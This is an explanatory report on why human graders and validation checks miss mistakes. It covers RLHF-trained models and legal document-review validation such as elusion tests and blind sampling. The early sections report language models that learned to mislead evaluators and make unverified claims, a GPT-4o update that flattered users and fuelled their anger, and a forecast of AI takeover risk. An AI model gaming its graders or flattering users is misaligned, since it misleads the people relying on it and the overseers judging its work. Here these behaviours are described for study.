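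Wen and colleagues' figures are therefore a poor guide to how much ordinary training misleads people, but better evidence of what can happen when the grader lacks the information to check an answer. Chandna and colleagues consider that risk plausible, and raters in real projects are sometimes in that position, as Anthropic's crowd workers were when they rewarded web links that did not work. In a related result, *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after training on human feedback, more than 80% of a model's responses earned the top rating, an increase of 48%. On the Marketplace benchmark, the model also made more unverified claims and used more empty rhetoric, vague wording and technically true but misleading statements.

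When a program can check the answer, a developer can reward correctness directly. Wen and colleagues also tried this. Their models gave more correct answers, and their wrong answers misled evaluators far less often. But the check must be thorough, because models rewarded for passing two simple tests wrote programs that failed the harder tests.

Checkable rewards also seem to do little to improve behaviour that the program does not check. Two of the models that Yang and colleagues tested, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, had a final stage of training on such rewards. Their sycophancy scores rose in five of six comparisons. Most changes were small, but OLMo 3's rate of echoing users' opinions rose from 81.8% to 93.5%.

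### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

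The tests before release were also misleading. Automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of those used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. A small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were worried about its tone and style, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI weighed the testers' doubts against the users' approval and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to block future releases over such doubts, even when user trials look good.

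The company made this early assessment a week after the release and did not separate the effect of the thumbs data from that of the other changes. OpenAI also suspected that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues have since found some support for that. Across 14 models, putting a matching user profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven points.

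The case also shows that while fresh ratings on a model's latest outputs can correct a reward model that has misread its raters, they don't help when the raters themselves like the wrong thing. The thumbs data came from people using ChatGPT, yet OpenAI thinks it probably amplified the problem. Wen and colleagues' evaluators approved between 48% and 70% of the trained models' wrong outputs, so new ratings from them would have rewarded many of the same mistakes.

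### Whether experts are harder to fool

There is little evidence on whether experts are harder to mislead than crowd workers. None of these experiments had both groups judge the same model before and after training, which a direct answer would require. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not vary their evaluators' ability. Their programmers were less easily misled than their readers, but the two groups did different tasks under different time limits.

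Experts should have an advantage with factual mistakes, because they notice errors that crowd workers miss. OpenAI's testers also sensed a problem that did not show up in its user trial, although they could not say exactly what was wrong. However, they were looking for faults, and the model had not been trained to please them. If a developer trained a model on experts' ratings, the mistakes most likely to survive would be those that experts overlook. Expert raters might delay the problem or confine it to subtler errors, but no evidence so far shows that they would prevent it.

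Even qualified people miss a lot when they work alone. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) recruited code reviewers from the contractors who rated ChatGPT's answers. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per example, but they found far fewer of the deliberately inserted bugs than AI models did, partly because they wrote shorter reviews and sometimes did not know the software libraries involved.

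### AI critics for raters

McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI built a model called CriticGPT to help raters find such faults. It reads a question and an answer and writes comments on possible mistakes. To produce its training data, contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code, described each one, and then rated several critiques of the altered code. The researchers asked them to choose bugs that an existing critic missed at least once in three attempts. They updated that critic twice, so later bugs were tested against a better version.

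Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time on mistakes that ChatGPT had made by itself. Contractors who used CriticGPT also wrote more thorough reviews than those working alone. The researchers then ran it on answers in ChatGPT's training data that a rater had called "flawless", most of which were not about code. When CriticGPT flagged a problem and a person checked it, the problem was serious enough to lower the rating substantially in 24% of cases. When a second person re-rated "flawless" answers without a critique, the rating fell that far in 6% of cases. The two figures are not directly comparable because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged.

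The critic also invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did. Contractors who worked with it removed some of these, but still made more false complaints than contractors working alone. McAleese and colleagues did not test whether a model trained on the assisted ratings would be better. They warn that critics could replace some human biases with new, more consistent ones, which might make training worse.

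Later studies give reasons to take that warning seriously. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters checked facts with an AI assistant. When the assistant was wrong and showed its verdict, evidence and reasoning, the raters did worse than they had without help. A legal expert in a 2026 comparison changed some labels after reading an AI system's reasoning. In a very small test in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people scored a research paper after reading the same AI critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the paper's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. One paper proves little, but a shared critique could easily produce this kind of agreement without making anyone more accurate, since raters who all see the same critic no longer make independent mistakes.

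Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training on human feedback who recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, doubts that better grading will be enough. He expects better graders to help only for the next few generations of models (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). In November 2026 he warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (quoted in Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). Part of his concern is that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). This is one researcher's forecast, and other experts disagree about the risk's size and timing.

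Experiments have measured a milder version of the same problem. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) summarises earlier work in which larger models were better critics but also wrote answers that were harder to criticise. It also cites a 2025 comparison of four ways for a weaker system to oversee a stronger one. Debate, in which models argue opposing sides before a judge, worked best for a given gap in ability, but every method failed more often as the stronger system improved.

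## The checks used in court-supervised document reviews

Legal teams look for labelling mistakes before, during and after a review. Most of their checks compare one person's labels with another's, so they miss any mistake that both people make. American courts have sometimes let the opposing side see part of the labelling, which can expose a narrow reading of the document request that all of a party's lawyers share.

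### Written instructions and briefings

A review begins with a written coding protocol, in which the subject-matter expert (SME) defines what is responsive and gives examples. Reviewers then don't have to guess at questions the SME has already settled. The protocol doesn't prevent mistakes caused by skimming a document, and if the SME misreads the request when writing it, everyone who follows it will make the same mistake.

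Some of the best recent evidence on these checks comes from an Irish lawsuit in which the administrators of a collapsed insurer sued its former auditors for about $1 billion. The insurer had more than 300 million documents. Before using Cormack and Grossman's continuous active learning (CAL) software on them, the administrators' team ran 18 months of tests with a budget of about €3 million. *Factors Affecting the Performance of Reviewers in a Large-Scale Technology-Assisted Review Project*, by Harbison, Grossman and colleagues, describes the behaviour of the reviewers, who were all experienced barristers working at commercial rates. The team sorted the auditors' requests into ten categories and briefed the barristers in pairs, giving both members the same material at the same time.

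Most pairs agreed on more than 80% of the documents they both read. But one pair agreed on only 56% in one category, even though its members conferred as they worked. Another pair had reached 89% in the same category.

Some barristers also drifted from their original definition of relevance. In one four-person review, the software gave everyone a similar mix of documents at each stage, but in their 35th batches the reviewers marked 3%, 25%, 59% and 100% of the documents relevant. The reviewer who marked 100% had adopted a much broader definition, although the right one was still in the briefing notes. *Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology-Assisted Review* (O'Halloran, McManus and colleagues, 2024) describes a plan to stop once fewer than 5% of documents were relevant in three consecutive batches of 200, a point that a strict reviewer would reach long before a generous one.

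Reviewers briefed in person by an SME can ask questions, but this helps only with misunderstandings that someone notices. Another solution is to have one senior lawyer train the software. In *Pyrrho v. MWB Property* (2016), the first English case on technology-assisted review (TAR), the High Court approved TAR for 3.1 million documents. One of the judge's ten reasons was that applying a senior lawyer's decisions to the whole collection would be more consistent than having many junior lawyers work independently. Using one trainer removes disagreement between trainers, but not the senior lawyer's own consistent mistakes. Both sides had agreed to use the software, so the judge heard no argument against it.

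### Second-level review

Once reviewers start labelling, more senior lawyers relabel a sample of their documents. The *overturn rate* is the share of the reviewers' labels in this sample that the senior lawyers change. It can reveal carelessness, as well as misunderstandings that the senior lawyers do not share.

When responsive documents are rare, a low overturn rate can hide the fact that a reviewer missed many of them. Suppose a reviewer labels 10,000 documents and marks 1,000 as responsive, of which 900 are. Another 270 responsive documents are among the 9,000 the reviewer rejected. A perfect second-level reviewer would overturn only 3.7% of the labels, but the first reviewer has missed 270 of 1,170 responsive documents, or 23%. Many teams would not find those 270, because second-level review typically covers only the documents already marked relevant, as O'Halloran and colleagues explain.

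In the Irish tests, each barrister also labelled 10% of their partner's documents, which quickly showed when the two were labelling differently. For five of the reviews, solicitors who knew the case well labelled the shared documents too. They disagreed with the barristers about as often as the barristers disagreed with each other, so Harbison and colleagues questioned whether the extra check was worthwhile.

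Their figures give some support to that doubt. If the solicitors had always been right and each barrister had made independent mistakes on 10% of documents, the solicitors would have agreed with each barrister on 90% of documents, and the barristers would have agreed with each other on only 82%. Four of the five reviews had no such gap. In the fifth, the solicitors agreed with each barrister on 74% of documents and the barristers agreed with each other on 66%, so the solicitors in that review may have been closer to a common standard.

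### Adjudication and the other side's experts

When two reviewers label a document differently, a senior lawyer can decide the correct label. This adjudication corrects one reviewer's mistake, but a wrong label stands if nobody disputes it, as with appeals to TREC's Topic Authority.

The adjudicator often has to choose between opposed readings of the request. For three categories, the Irish team had pairs of barristers grade documents on a four-point scale from "strongly agree" to "not relevant". In one category, the two barristers' grades differed by at least two points on 20% of the documents.

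An adjudicator who works for the responding party may also favour a narrow reading, since a broad one would mean giving more documents to the opponent. Two American cases in 2012 dealt with this by involving the opponent early.

*Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* was a sex discrimination case with about three million emails. The defendant, the public relations firm MSL, planned to build a seed set by labelling a random sample of 2,399 emails and adding others found by keyword search and similar methods. MSL agreed to show the plaintiffs every non-privileged document in the set, including those it had marked irrelevant, so that they could object to the labels. It would then correct the software over seven rounds of at least 500 documents each, and finally label 2,399 of the documents the software had rejected. The plaintiffs could see the non-privileged documents from these stages too.

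This arrangement can catch a misreading that all of MSL's lawyers share. It works only for types of document that appear in the shared sets, and the plaintiffs still have to persuade MSL or the judge that a label is wrong.

In the *Actos* litigation, over whether a diabetes drug caused bladder cancer, the protocol had each side nominate three experts, and the six labelled the control set and training documents together. The manufacturer, Takeda, could first remove privileged documents, and the plaintiffs' experts had to keep what they saw confidential. Joint labelling brings out disagreements before the software learns from either side's labels. But it takes a lot of cooperation between opponents, and all six experts can still agree on a wrong label because they overlooked the same sentence.

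Andrew Peck, the judge in *Da Silva Moore*, considered disclosure again in 2015 in *Rio Tinto v. Vale*, a dispute between two mining companies. He called it "black letter law" that courts would let a responding party use TAR. Courts had not settled whether that party had to reveal its training documents, and he did not need to decide because the companies had agreed to disclose the non-privileged documents in their control sets. He observed that the seed set matters much less with CAL. A requesting party could also check the work in other ways, such as estimating recall at the end, looking for gaps in what it received, and sampling the documents marked non-responsive. He warned against holding TAR to a higher standard than keyword searches or manual review because that would discourage people from using it.

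### Control sets

In TAR 1.0, a control set can show that a classifier needs more training, but it can't show mistakes in its own labels. The team labels the control set at the start, so the labels may also reflect an understanding of the case that its lawyers later abandon.

Control sets also work badly when responsive documents are rare. If 1% of a collection is responsive, a random control set of 2,000 documents will contain about 20 responsive ones. A classifier that finds 16 of the 20 has an estimated recall of 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 94%. *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size*, published by ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, gives this as one reason elusion tests have been joining or replacing control sets as the industry's preferred check.

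### What an elusion test misses

In a CAL review, a team usually runs an elusion test on the documents that nobody has read. Suppose a team has a million documents. Reviewers have marked 60,000 responsive and rejected 90,000, and the software has left 850,000 unread. The team labels a random 2,000 of the unread documents and finds 16 responsive ones, or 0.8%. That implies about 6,800 in the whole unread group. The usual calculation is then

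estimated recall = 60,000 / (60,000 + 6,800) = 90%

The test can reveal documents that the software should have shown to a reviewer. But the recall calculation treats reviewers' decisions on all 150,000 documents they read as correct. The sample comes only from unread documents, so it cannot include responsive documents that reviewers wrongly rejected. Documents that reviewers wrongly marked responsive also count as responsive documents found. Both mistakes make recall look higher than it is. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* describes a 2026 review in which an elusion test put recall at 100%, while an expert's blind review of a random sample from the whole collection put it at 64%.

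The people labelling the sample also know that it isn't supposed to contain responsive documents. They are often the original reviewers, who want to finish and get a good result. If they marked half of the 16 responsive documents in the example as non-responsive, estimated recall would rise to 95%. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) compares such reviewers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from people who knew the answer.

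### The Broiler Chicken protocol

A 2018 order in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation*, a case against chicken producers, addresses both problems. Gilbert (2018), in *Order Regarding Search Methodology for Electronically Stored Information*, set out a final test for every party's review, with or without TAR. Maura Grossman, Cormack's co-author, also signed the order as special master, an expert the court appointed to supervise this part of the case.

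For a TAR review, the test works as follows:

1. The responding party divides its documents into those the review identified as responsive, those a human reviewer rejected, and those the TAR process excluded from human review.
2. It draws random samples of 500, 500 and 2,000 documents from these groups. If the party did not use TAR, it samples 500 accepted documents and 2,500 rejected ones.
3. It mixes the 3,000 documents together and removes any sign of where they came from or how anyone labelled them.
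4. An SME, who must be a lawyer familiar with the requests and the issues in the case, labels all 3,000.
5. The party estimates recall. It gives the opponent and the special master the calculation, a table of the SME's labels, and a copy of each responsive, non-privileged document that the review had missed.
6. The two sides discuss whether the review is substantially complete. If they cannot agree, the special master decides, and either side can ask the judge to reconsider.

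Applied to the same million documents, the test might produce these invented results:

| Group | Documents | Sample | Responsive in sample | Estimated responsive in group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked responsive | 60,000 | 500 | 425 | 51,000 |
| Rejected by a reviewer | 90,000 | 500 | 60 | 10,800 |
| Never reviewed | 850,000 | 2,000 | 16 | 6,800 |

Each estimate in the last column is the size of the group multiplied by the share of its sample that is responsive. These estimates give:

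estimated recall = 51,000 / (51,000 + 10,800 + 6,800) = 74%

The elusion test gave an estimated recall of 90% for the same review. Reviewers had seen and rejected most of the missed documents, so relabelling the rejected documents would help more than improving the software. The subject-matter expert also has less reason to be strict with the mixed sample, because about one in six of its documents is responsive and nothing hints at which ones.

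Gilbert's order describes recall of about 70% to 80% as consistent with an adequate review, but doesn't treat that range as a pass mark. The parties must also consider what the review missed. A team with 74% recall might reasonably stop if the missed documents were mostly near-copies of ones it had already found. If the missed documents included new and important evidence, the team would have to continue the review and might have to repeat the test.

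The blind sample catches mistakes by both the software and the reviewers, but not a mistaken standard that the SME shares with them. The order allows the SME to be someone who took part in the original review, and that person may have taught the reviewers the wrong rule. The opponent cannot check whether the SME was too strict because it doesn't receive the documents that the SME labelled non-responsive.

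The test also covers only documents that were still in the collection when the review began. Many teams use keywords to remove documents before then, and the losses at each stage compound. *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery* (Grossman and Cormack, 2020) gives an example in which keywords, TAR and human reviewers each find 70% of the responsive documents that reach them, so together they find only 34%. In Grossman and Cormack's view, the judge in the 2013 *Biomet* litigation overlooked this. The judge concluded that a "comparatively modest number of documents" was missing, even though the keywords alone had found only about 60% of the responsive documents.

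### Blind validation in the Irish case

The Irish team used a similar blind test to compare Cormack and Grossman's software with a leading commercial TAR tool. They tested both on 169,000 documents, which they sorted into eleven groups by which tool had found each document and how the barristers had labelled it. An independent reviewer who did not know the earlier labels then labelled samples from all eleven groups, including 1,600 documents that neither tool had found. For the commercial tool, the team also ran the elusion test that its maker recommended, once with the original reviewers and once with others.

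The lawsuit settled before the team could finish, so the blind test covers only six of the ten categories. The table gives the commercial tool's estimated recall. Two papers by the same five people report the blind results differently, so the table includes both versions.

| Category | Blind test (O'Halloran and colleagues) | Blind test (Harbison and colleagues) | Elusion test, original reviewers | Elusion test, other reviewers |
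|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 73% | 94% | 94% |
| 3 | 69% | 88% | 89% | 98% |
| 4 | 54% | 54% | 40% | 54% |
| 5 | 24% | 25% | 40% | 32% |
| 7 | 42% | 43% | 67% | 93% |
| 9 | 55% | 59% | 91% | 40% |

O'Halloran and colleagues say lawyers should stop using elusion tests, which overstated recall by 16 to 36 percentage points in five categories. The results support their warning but are less uniform than it suggests. In category 4, the original reviewers' elusion test gave a lower recall estimate than the blind test, and the gap between the two tests in category 3 almost disappears with Harbison and colleagues' numbers. Using different reviewers did not reliably bring the elusion estimates closer to the blind ones.

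A vague request can make an elusion test almost useless. Category 6 was so ambiguous that reviewers could justify rejecting nearly every document in the elusion sample, so its two elusion tests gave recall figures of 98% and 100%.

Two of the five researchers, Cormack and Grossman, developed the software that did better in these tests, which is a reason for caution about the comparison between the tools. It is less of a concern for the elusion test's flaws, which follow from how that test works.

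*Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack, Grossman and colleagues, 2024), by the same five people, also draws on the Irish case but goes further, arguing that a recall estimate is valid only if the labels behind it are independent of the review, and useful only for comparing one method with another. In many lawsuits, the same reviewers' decisions train the software, determine when it stops and measure how well it did. The paper proposes two ways of building blind labels into a TAR review so that lawyers can compare its recall with what an exhaustive manual review would have achieved.

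Suppose a blind assessor marks 100 sampled documents as relevant. The TAR review found 70 of them, and lawyers reading the whole collection would have found 68. TAR has done no worse than manual review, although 70% recall sounds poor by itself. Much of the shortfall may come from differences between the assessor's idea of relevance and everyone else's. Judge Peck had set a similar goal in *Da Silva Moore*, in a passage that Grossman and Cormack's *Selected Court Citations* reproduces. He wanted higher recall and precision than another method would give, at a cost proportionate to the value of the case.

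### Who has a reason to look for mistakes

These checks depend partly on people who benefit from finding errors. A requesting party wants evidence that its opponent would rather not hand over, so it has a strong reason to question a suspiciously small production.

eDiscovery Today's *Random Sample of Training Documents Granted by Court* (2026) describes a July 2026 dispute in *FTC v. Uber*. Uber had handed over about 18,000 documents and said that it was a quarter of the way through. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) considered the implied total of 72,000 shockingly low. Uber replied that the estimate left out messages from Slack, its workplace chat system, and that the total would be about 156,000. Uber's reviewers were marking about 10% of documents responsive. Uber thought this was because the search terms were broad, but the FTC suspected that the reviewers were too strict.

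Judge Thomas Hixson saw no way to settle this without data, so he ordered Uber to hand over a random sample of 300 non-privileged documents that reviewers had marked non-responsive in its initial seed set. If the sample showed that Uber had trained the software badly, he could order Uber to retrain it. This check can reveal that reviewers applied too narrow a standard, a problem that Uber's own second-level reviewers and subject-matter experts could miss if they share that standard.

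The responding party's lawyers also take a personal risk if they rely on a test that makes their review look better than it is. Under Rule 26(g) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer must sign each discovery response, certifying that it follows the rules and rests on a reasonable inquiry. If the certification breaks the rule without substantial justification, the judge must sanction the lawyer, the client or both.

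The rule requires a reasonable search, with a burden proportionate to factors such as the amount at stake and the importance of the evidence. In *Da Silva Moore*, the plaintiffs argued that MSL's lawyers could not certify a TAR production as complete. Judge Peck answered that the rule did not require them to, and that no lawyer could honestly do so with three million emails, whatever the search method.

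Proportionality limits how much checking an opponent can demand, but it does not let the responding party stop reviewing wherever it likes. MSL wanted to review only the 40,000 highest-ranked documents. Judge Peck refused to approve that limit in advance because he could not judge whether it was proportionate without knowing what would go unreviewed.

These incentives also encourage people to choose checks that make them look good. O'Halloran and colleagues complain that the legal emphasis on high recall has led people to game the tests.

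### Cost, secrecy and small samples

Blind validation of the 3,000-document sample in *Broiler Chicken* would take a subject-matter expert 60 hours and cost $30,000, assuming the expert labels 50 documents an hour and charges $500 an hour. That is little compared with the cost of a multimillion-dollar review, but hard to justify in a modest case. The *Broiler Chicken* order allows a party to object that the sample is too large.

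Responding parties also object to revealing how their lawyers think. American law protects *work product*, the material that lawyers prepare for a lawsuit, and Uber argued that this protection covered the documents it had used to train its software. Judge Hixson rejected the argument, reasoning that if handing over non-responsive documents would reveal the lawyers' thinking, so would handing over responsive ones, and no review could ever produce any documents. He also cited *Winfield v. City of New York*, a 2017 case in which the court ordered disclosure of a similar sample of 300 documents.

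His reasoning does not remove every concern. A party must hand over responsive documents anyway, but non-responsive ones may contain business secrets or embarrassing material that the opponent never had a right to see. A small random sample reveals much less of this material than the whole seed set would.

Samples of this size can miss rare problems. In the *Broiler Chicken* example, the margin of error on the 74% recall estimate is about five percentage points either way. Each responsive document in the unread sample represents 425 in the collection, and a single crucial memo among the 850,000 unread documents has a one in 425 chance of being sampled. If reviewers had wrongly rejected 5% of the documents in that group, Uber's sample of 300 would probably include about 15 mistakes. If they had wrongly rejected one in a thousand, about three-quarters of such samples would contain no mistakes.

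Even a very large sample would measure recall only by one person's standard. Cormack and Grossman (2026) stress in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* that a subject-matter expert's labels are not infallible, and that disagreement does not make either review unreasonable.

### What courts now require

American courts accept technology-assisted review (TAR) but have not settled on one way to check it. Responding parties often rely on a principle from the Sedona Conference, a legal research group, that they are best placed to choose their own search methods. In *Pretrial Order No. 9* (2024), issued in the litigation over sexual assaults on Uber passengers, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California refused to write this principle into the parties' agreement. The order required Uber to disclose its estimated recall and the numbers used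 to calculate it. Uber also could not pause for validation until it had reviewed at least two consecutive batches of the software's highest-ranked remaining documents, totalling at least 1,000 documents, and found no more than 10% responsive. But the order let Uber use keywords before TAR. It also did not require Uber to agree on a set of training documents with the plaintiffs, because continuous active learning (CAL) does not need a separate training stage.

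In 2025, Judge Singh went further in litigation over insulin prices, ordering Express Scripts, a company that manages prescription drug benefits, to validate its review with the *Broiler Chicken* method. Express Scripts had wanted to use an elusion set that left out documents that had been through quality control, according to eDiscovery Today's *Informal Discovery Dispute* (2025). Judge Singh feared that this would make the recall figure opaque and unreliable. In the ruling, which ACEDS quotes, the judge accepted that a responding party is normally best placed to choose its method but required it to show that the method is reasonable.

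In *FTC v. Uber*, Judge Hixson ordered the sample of training documents but refused to raise the agreed recall target from 75% to 85%, because Uber had only 11 days left to finish. Later that month, the parties to litigation against Zelis, a healthcare payments company, were still asking a federal court to decide how to validate a TAR review (*Joint Status Report*, 2026). They also disagreed about whether to allow TAR 1.0 and how to test the search terms.

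## A 2026 comparison of expert, reviewers and generative AI

In June 2026 the American law firm Redgrave LLP published *Generative AI for Complex Document Review*, a working paper by Robert Keeling, the firm's co-managing partner, and three colleagues. In the study, a subject-matter expert, a team of reviewers, a trained classifier and a generative AI tool all judged documents from one collection. The headline result was that the AI tool found 88% of the responsive documents, compared with 64% for the human team. In October, Cormack and Grossman reanalysed the data and concluded that the two figures are not comparable.

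### Two reviews of one collection

Redgrave took 45,004 documents of the opioid manufacturer Mallinckrodt from a public archive and chose a difficult test of responsiveness. A document had to contain evidence that someone had complied with, violated or recklessly disregarded federal rules on drug marketing and controlled substances. Keeling explains in *Results Are In* that a mention of opioids or sales was not enough.

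In the first review, 24 reviewers read 34,409 of the documents in the order that active-learning software ranked them, and the documents they marked responsive were the result. In the second, a lawyer wrote instructions for aiR for Review, a generative AI tool, which then labelled every document. The documents it marked responsive were the result, and nobody read them to confirm the labels.

An independent expert then labelled a random sample of 1,000 documents without seeing any earlier labels and found 73 responsive. The results below treat his labels as correct, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

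| | Active learning with 24 reviewers | aiR |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 64.4% (52.3% to 75.3%) | 87.7% (77.9% to 94.2%) |
| Precision | 39.2% (30.4% to 48.4%) | 28.6% (22.8% to 35.0%) |
| Elusion | 3% | 1% |
| Human hours | 1,123 | 18 |

The percentages imply that the team found 47 of the expert's 73 documents and aiR found 64. But aiR also marked about 160 sampled documents that the expert rejected. Across the whole collection, it must have marked roughly 10,000 documents, more than 7,000 of them wrongly by his standard. If a party wanted people to read those 10,000 before handing them over, that would take another 200 hours at 50 documents an hour. The 18 hours do not include this check.

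Keeling argues that precision was low partly because responsive documents were rare. If aiR's error rates stayed the same, its precision would be about 56% when 20% of documents were responsive and about 5% when only 1% were, which supports his argument. Cormack and Grossman point out that responsive documents may well be rarer in the full Mallinckrodt archive of 1.4 million documents than in Redgrave's subset.

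### What the vendors did

The software company Relativity makes both the active-learning software and aiR. It distributes the paper through a download page, *Putting Gen AI to the Test*, that advertises a 98% reduction in review hours, and it published Keeling's summary on its blog. The trade site eDiscovery Today, which repeated the findings in *5 Lessons from an Independent Study of aiR for Review* (2026), discloses that Relativity sponsors the site.

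The review company Cimplifi hosted the documents and supplied the reviewers, whom Redgrave supervised. According to Cimplifi's *Supporting a Data Driven Look at AI Accuracy in Document Review* (2026), the company was a neutral participant and its reviewers did not know they were in a study. This is a strength of the design, because the reviewers had no reason to work differently from usual. Cimplifi also describes the exercise as a baseline, to which it would add quality control, validation and expert oversight for a paying client. The reviewers' results may therefore be worse than a law firm would accept in practice, which was also a problem with the first-pass labels from TREC 2009.

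Redgrave let Cormack and Grossman have the case-study data, so outsiders can check the scoring. They cannot repeat the AI half of the study, because the instructions given to aiR and the method of developing them remain confidential.

### Where the expert and the reviewers disagreed

After the main review, the team also labelled the 10,595 documents it had not reached, so the reviewers and the expert can be compared on all 1,000 sampled documents. Cormack and Grossman report that the reviewers rejected 34% of the documents the expert marked responsive, that he rejected 61% of those they marked responsive, and that the overlap was 0.322. The counts in this table were reconstructed from those percentages and could be off by about one document.

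| | Expert: responsive | Expert: not responsive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reviewers: responsive** | 48 | 76 | 124 |
| **Reviewers: not responsive** | 25 | 851 | 876 |
| **Total** | 73 | 927 | 1,000 |

The expert and the reviewers gave the same label to about 90% of the documents, and kappa works out at 0.44. That is close to the figures for NIST's assessors and better than those for the Verizon teams, so these reviewers were not unusually bad.

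The reviewers marked far more documents responsive than the expert did, yet they missed a third of the documents he marked responsive. General strictness or generosity can't explain both. Either the reviewers made many mistakes in both directions, or they had a different idea of what counts as evidence of compliance. Cormack and Grossman favour the second explanation. They add that whoever wrote aiR's instructions also had an idea of responsiveness, and that aiR may have scored well because that idea happened to be closer to the expert's. With one expert, one team and one set of instructions, nobody can tell how much of aiR's score was due to the quality of the tool and how much to this chance agreement.

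### How the team's own check reported 100% recall

ACEDS used this review to illustrate the weakness of elusion tests. In *Gen AI TAR*, a close reading of the paper, the analyst Cameron reports that the team used the standard method to sample the documents it had set aside, which gave a recall estimate of 100%.

The reconstructed counts show how that could happen without anyone cheating or labelling carelessly. Through active learning, the reviewers had seen about 71 of the expert's 73 documents. They marked 47 of these responsive and rejected the other 24. Only two documents were still unread, so an elusion test could find only those two.

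The recall formula also counted as found everything the reviewers had marked responsive in the main review, about 120 of the sampled documents. So even if the expert himself had labelled the entire unread pile, the calculation would have been

estimated recall = 120 / (120 + 2) = 98%

A modest random sample of the unread documents could easily contain no responsive ones, which would make the estimate 100%. The expert's blind sample came from the whole collection, as the *Broiler Chicken* order requires, and it included the 24 rejections. Cameron concludes that lawyers have to validate the people and the software together.

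### Who has the last word

Cormack and Grossman's main objection is that the study compared the two tools on different tasks. Reviewers could veto anything that active learning found, but not what aiR found. Cormack and Grossman therefore scored both tools with and without the reviewers' veto.

| Who makes the final decision | Recall, active learning | Recall, aiR |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewers | 64% | 59.5% |
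| The software | 97.2% | 88% |

Cormack and Grossman write that aiR is comparable to active learning under either rule, but not superior. The table makes the comparison look fairer than it is. When reviewers make the final decision, no tool can get above about 66%, because they reject the rest of the expert's responsive documents whenever they see them. The first row therefore mostly measures the reviewers. In the second row, active learning reaches 97.2% by handing over all 34,409 documents it had shown the team, about 91% of which the expert would call unresponsive. Cormack and Grossman concede that reviewing so many documents would probably be disproportionate if the software's decisions were going to be final anyway. aiR reached 88% with less than a third as many documents.

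The stronger alternative to aiR is Cormack and Grossman's own method, S-CAL ("scalable continuous active learning"). People label a fixed statistical sample, here 2,000 documents, and S-CAL then classifies the rest and estimates its own recall and precision at each possible cut-off. Cormack and Grossman trained it on the reviewers' existing labels, leaving out the expert's 1,000 documents, and repeated this 20 times. Its results were within the margin of error of aiR's. The researchers also report that S-CAL can reach any level of recall the user chooses, whereas aiR offered only two usable cut-offs, one strict and one liberal. The liberal cut-off, which produced the 88%, includes documents that aiR had labelled "marginal" or "error".

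Labelling 2,000 documents would take contract reviewers about 40 hours, or $2,000 at the $50 an hour assumed earlier. Once the text has been prepared, S-CAL trains and runs in seconds on an ordinary computer. The 18 hours of expert time behind aiR would cost $9,000 at $500 an hour, plus a software fee that outsiders can't calculate because Relativity declined to tell Cormack and Grossman how much use a subscription covers or what the overage costs. This comparison favours S-CAL, but its inventors ran it retrospectively on existing labels, and a live project might go less smoothly.

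Keeling's comparison may still help a client, who buys a whole workflow. Of the two workflows compared, the one with aiR would have produced more of the documents that this expert considered responsive. This does not show that generative AI is better than a classifier at recognising responsive documents.

The two sides have argued about human review before. *Humans Against the Machines*, by Keeling, Chhatwal and colleagues, defended their earlier article, which reported that attorney review significantly improved a production compared with predictive coding alone. Grossman and Cormack had alleged a material error in that article. In the Redgrave data, the reviewers' decisions raised the precision of active learning from about 9% to 39% but cut its recall from 97% to 64%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how serious a missed document is compared with an unnecessary one.

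### Whether the reviewers mistaught the classifier

Cameron gives a second reason for the low recall. When a reviewer wrongly rejects a document, the mistake "teaches the system". If that had done serious harm, active learning would have ranked similar documents low and left many of them unread, but it left about two of 73 unread.

The 97.2% is weaker evidence than it seems, though, because the team read 34,409 documents, or 76% of the collection. Reading that many in random order would have found about 76% of the responsive ones, and even a badly trained classifier could have reached a high figure after that much reading. The poor training would have meant reading more documents to reach the same figure, as it did when Webber and Pickens changed the trainer.

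S-CAL learned from the same reviewers and, according to Cormack and Grossman, outperformed Relativity's active learning throughout. The reviewers' labels were therefore good enough to produce a better ranking than the one the team used, so at least some of the extra reading came from the software or how the team used it. How much came from the labels is unknown because nobody trained a classifier on an expert's labels for this collection.

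The classifier may even have been slightly more accurate than the reviewers whose labels trained it. At the point where S-CAL estimated its recall and precision to be equal, its overlap with the expert was 0.361, compared with 0.322 for the reviewers. One would expect this if some of the reviewers' errors were random and cancelled out in training, and Cormack and Grossman say that it agrees with their earlier results.

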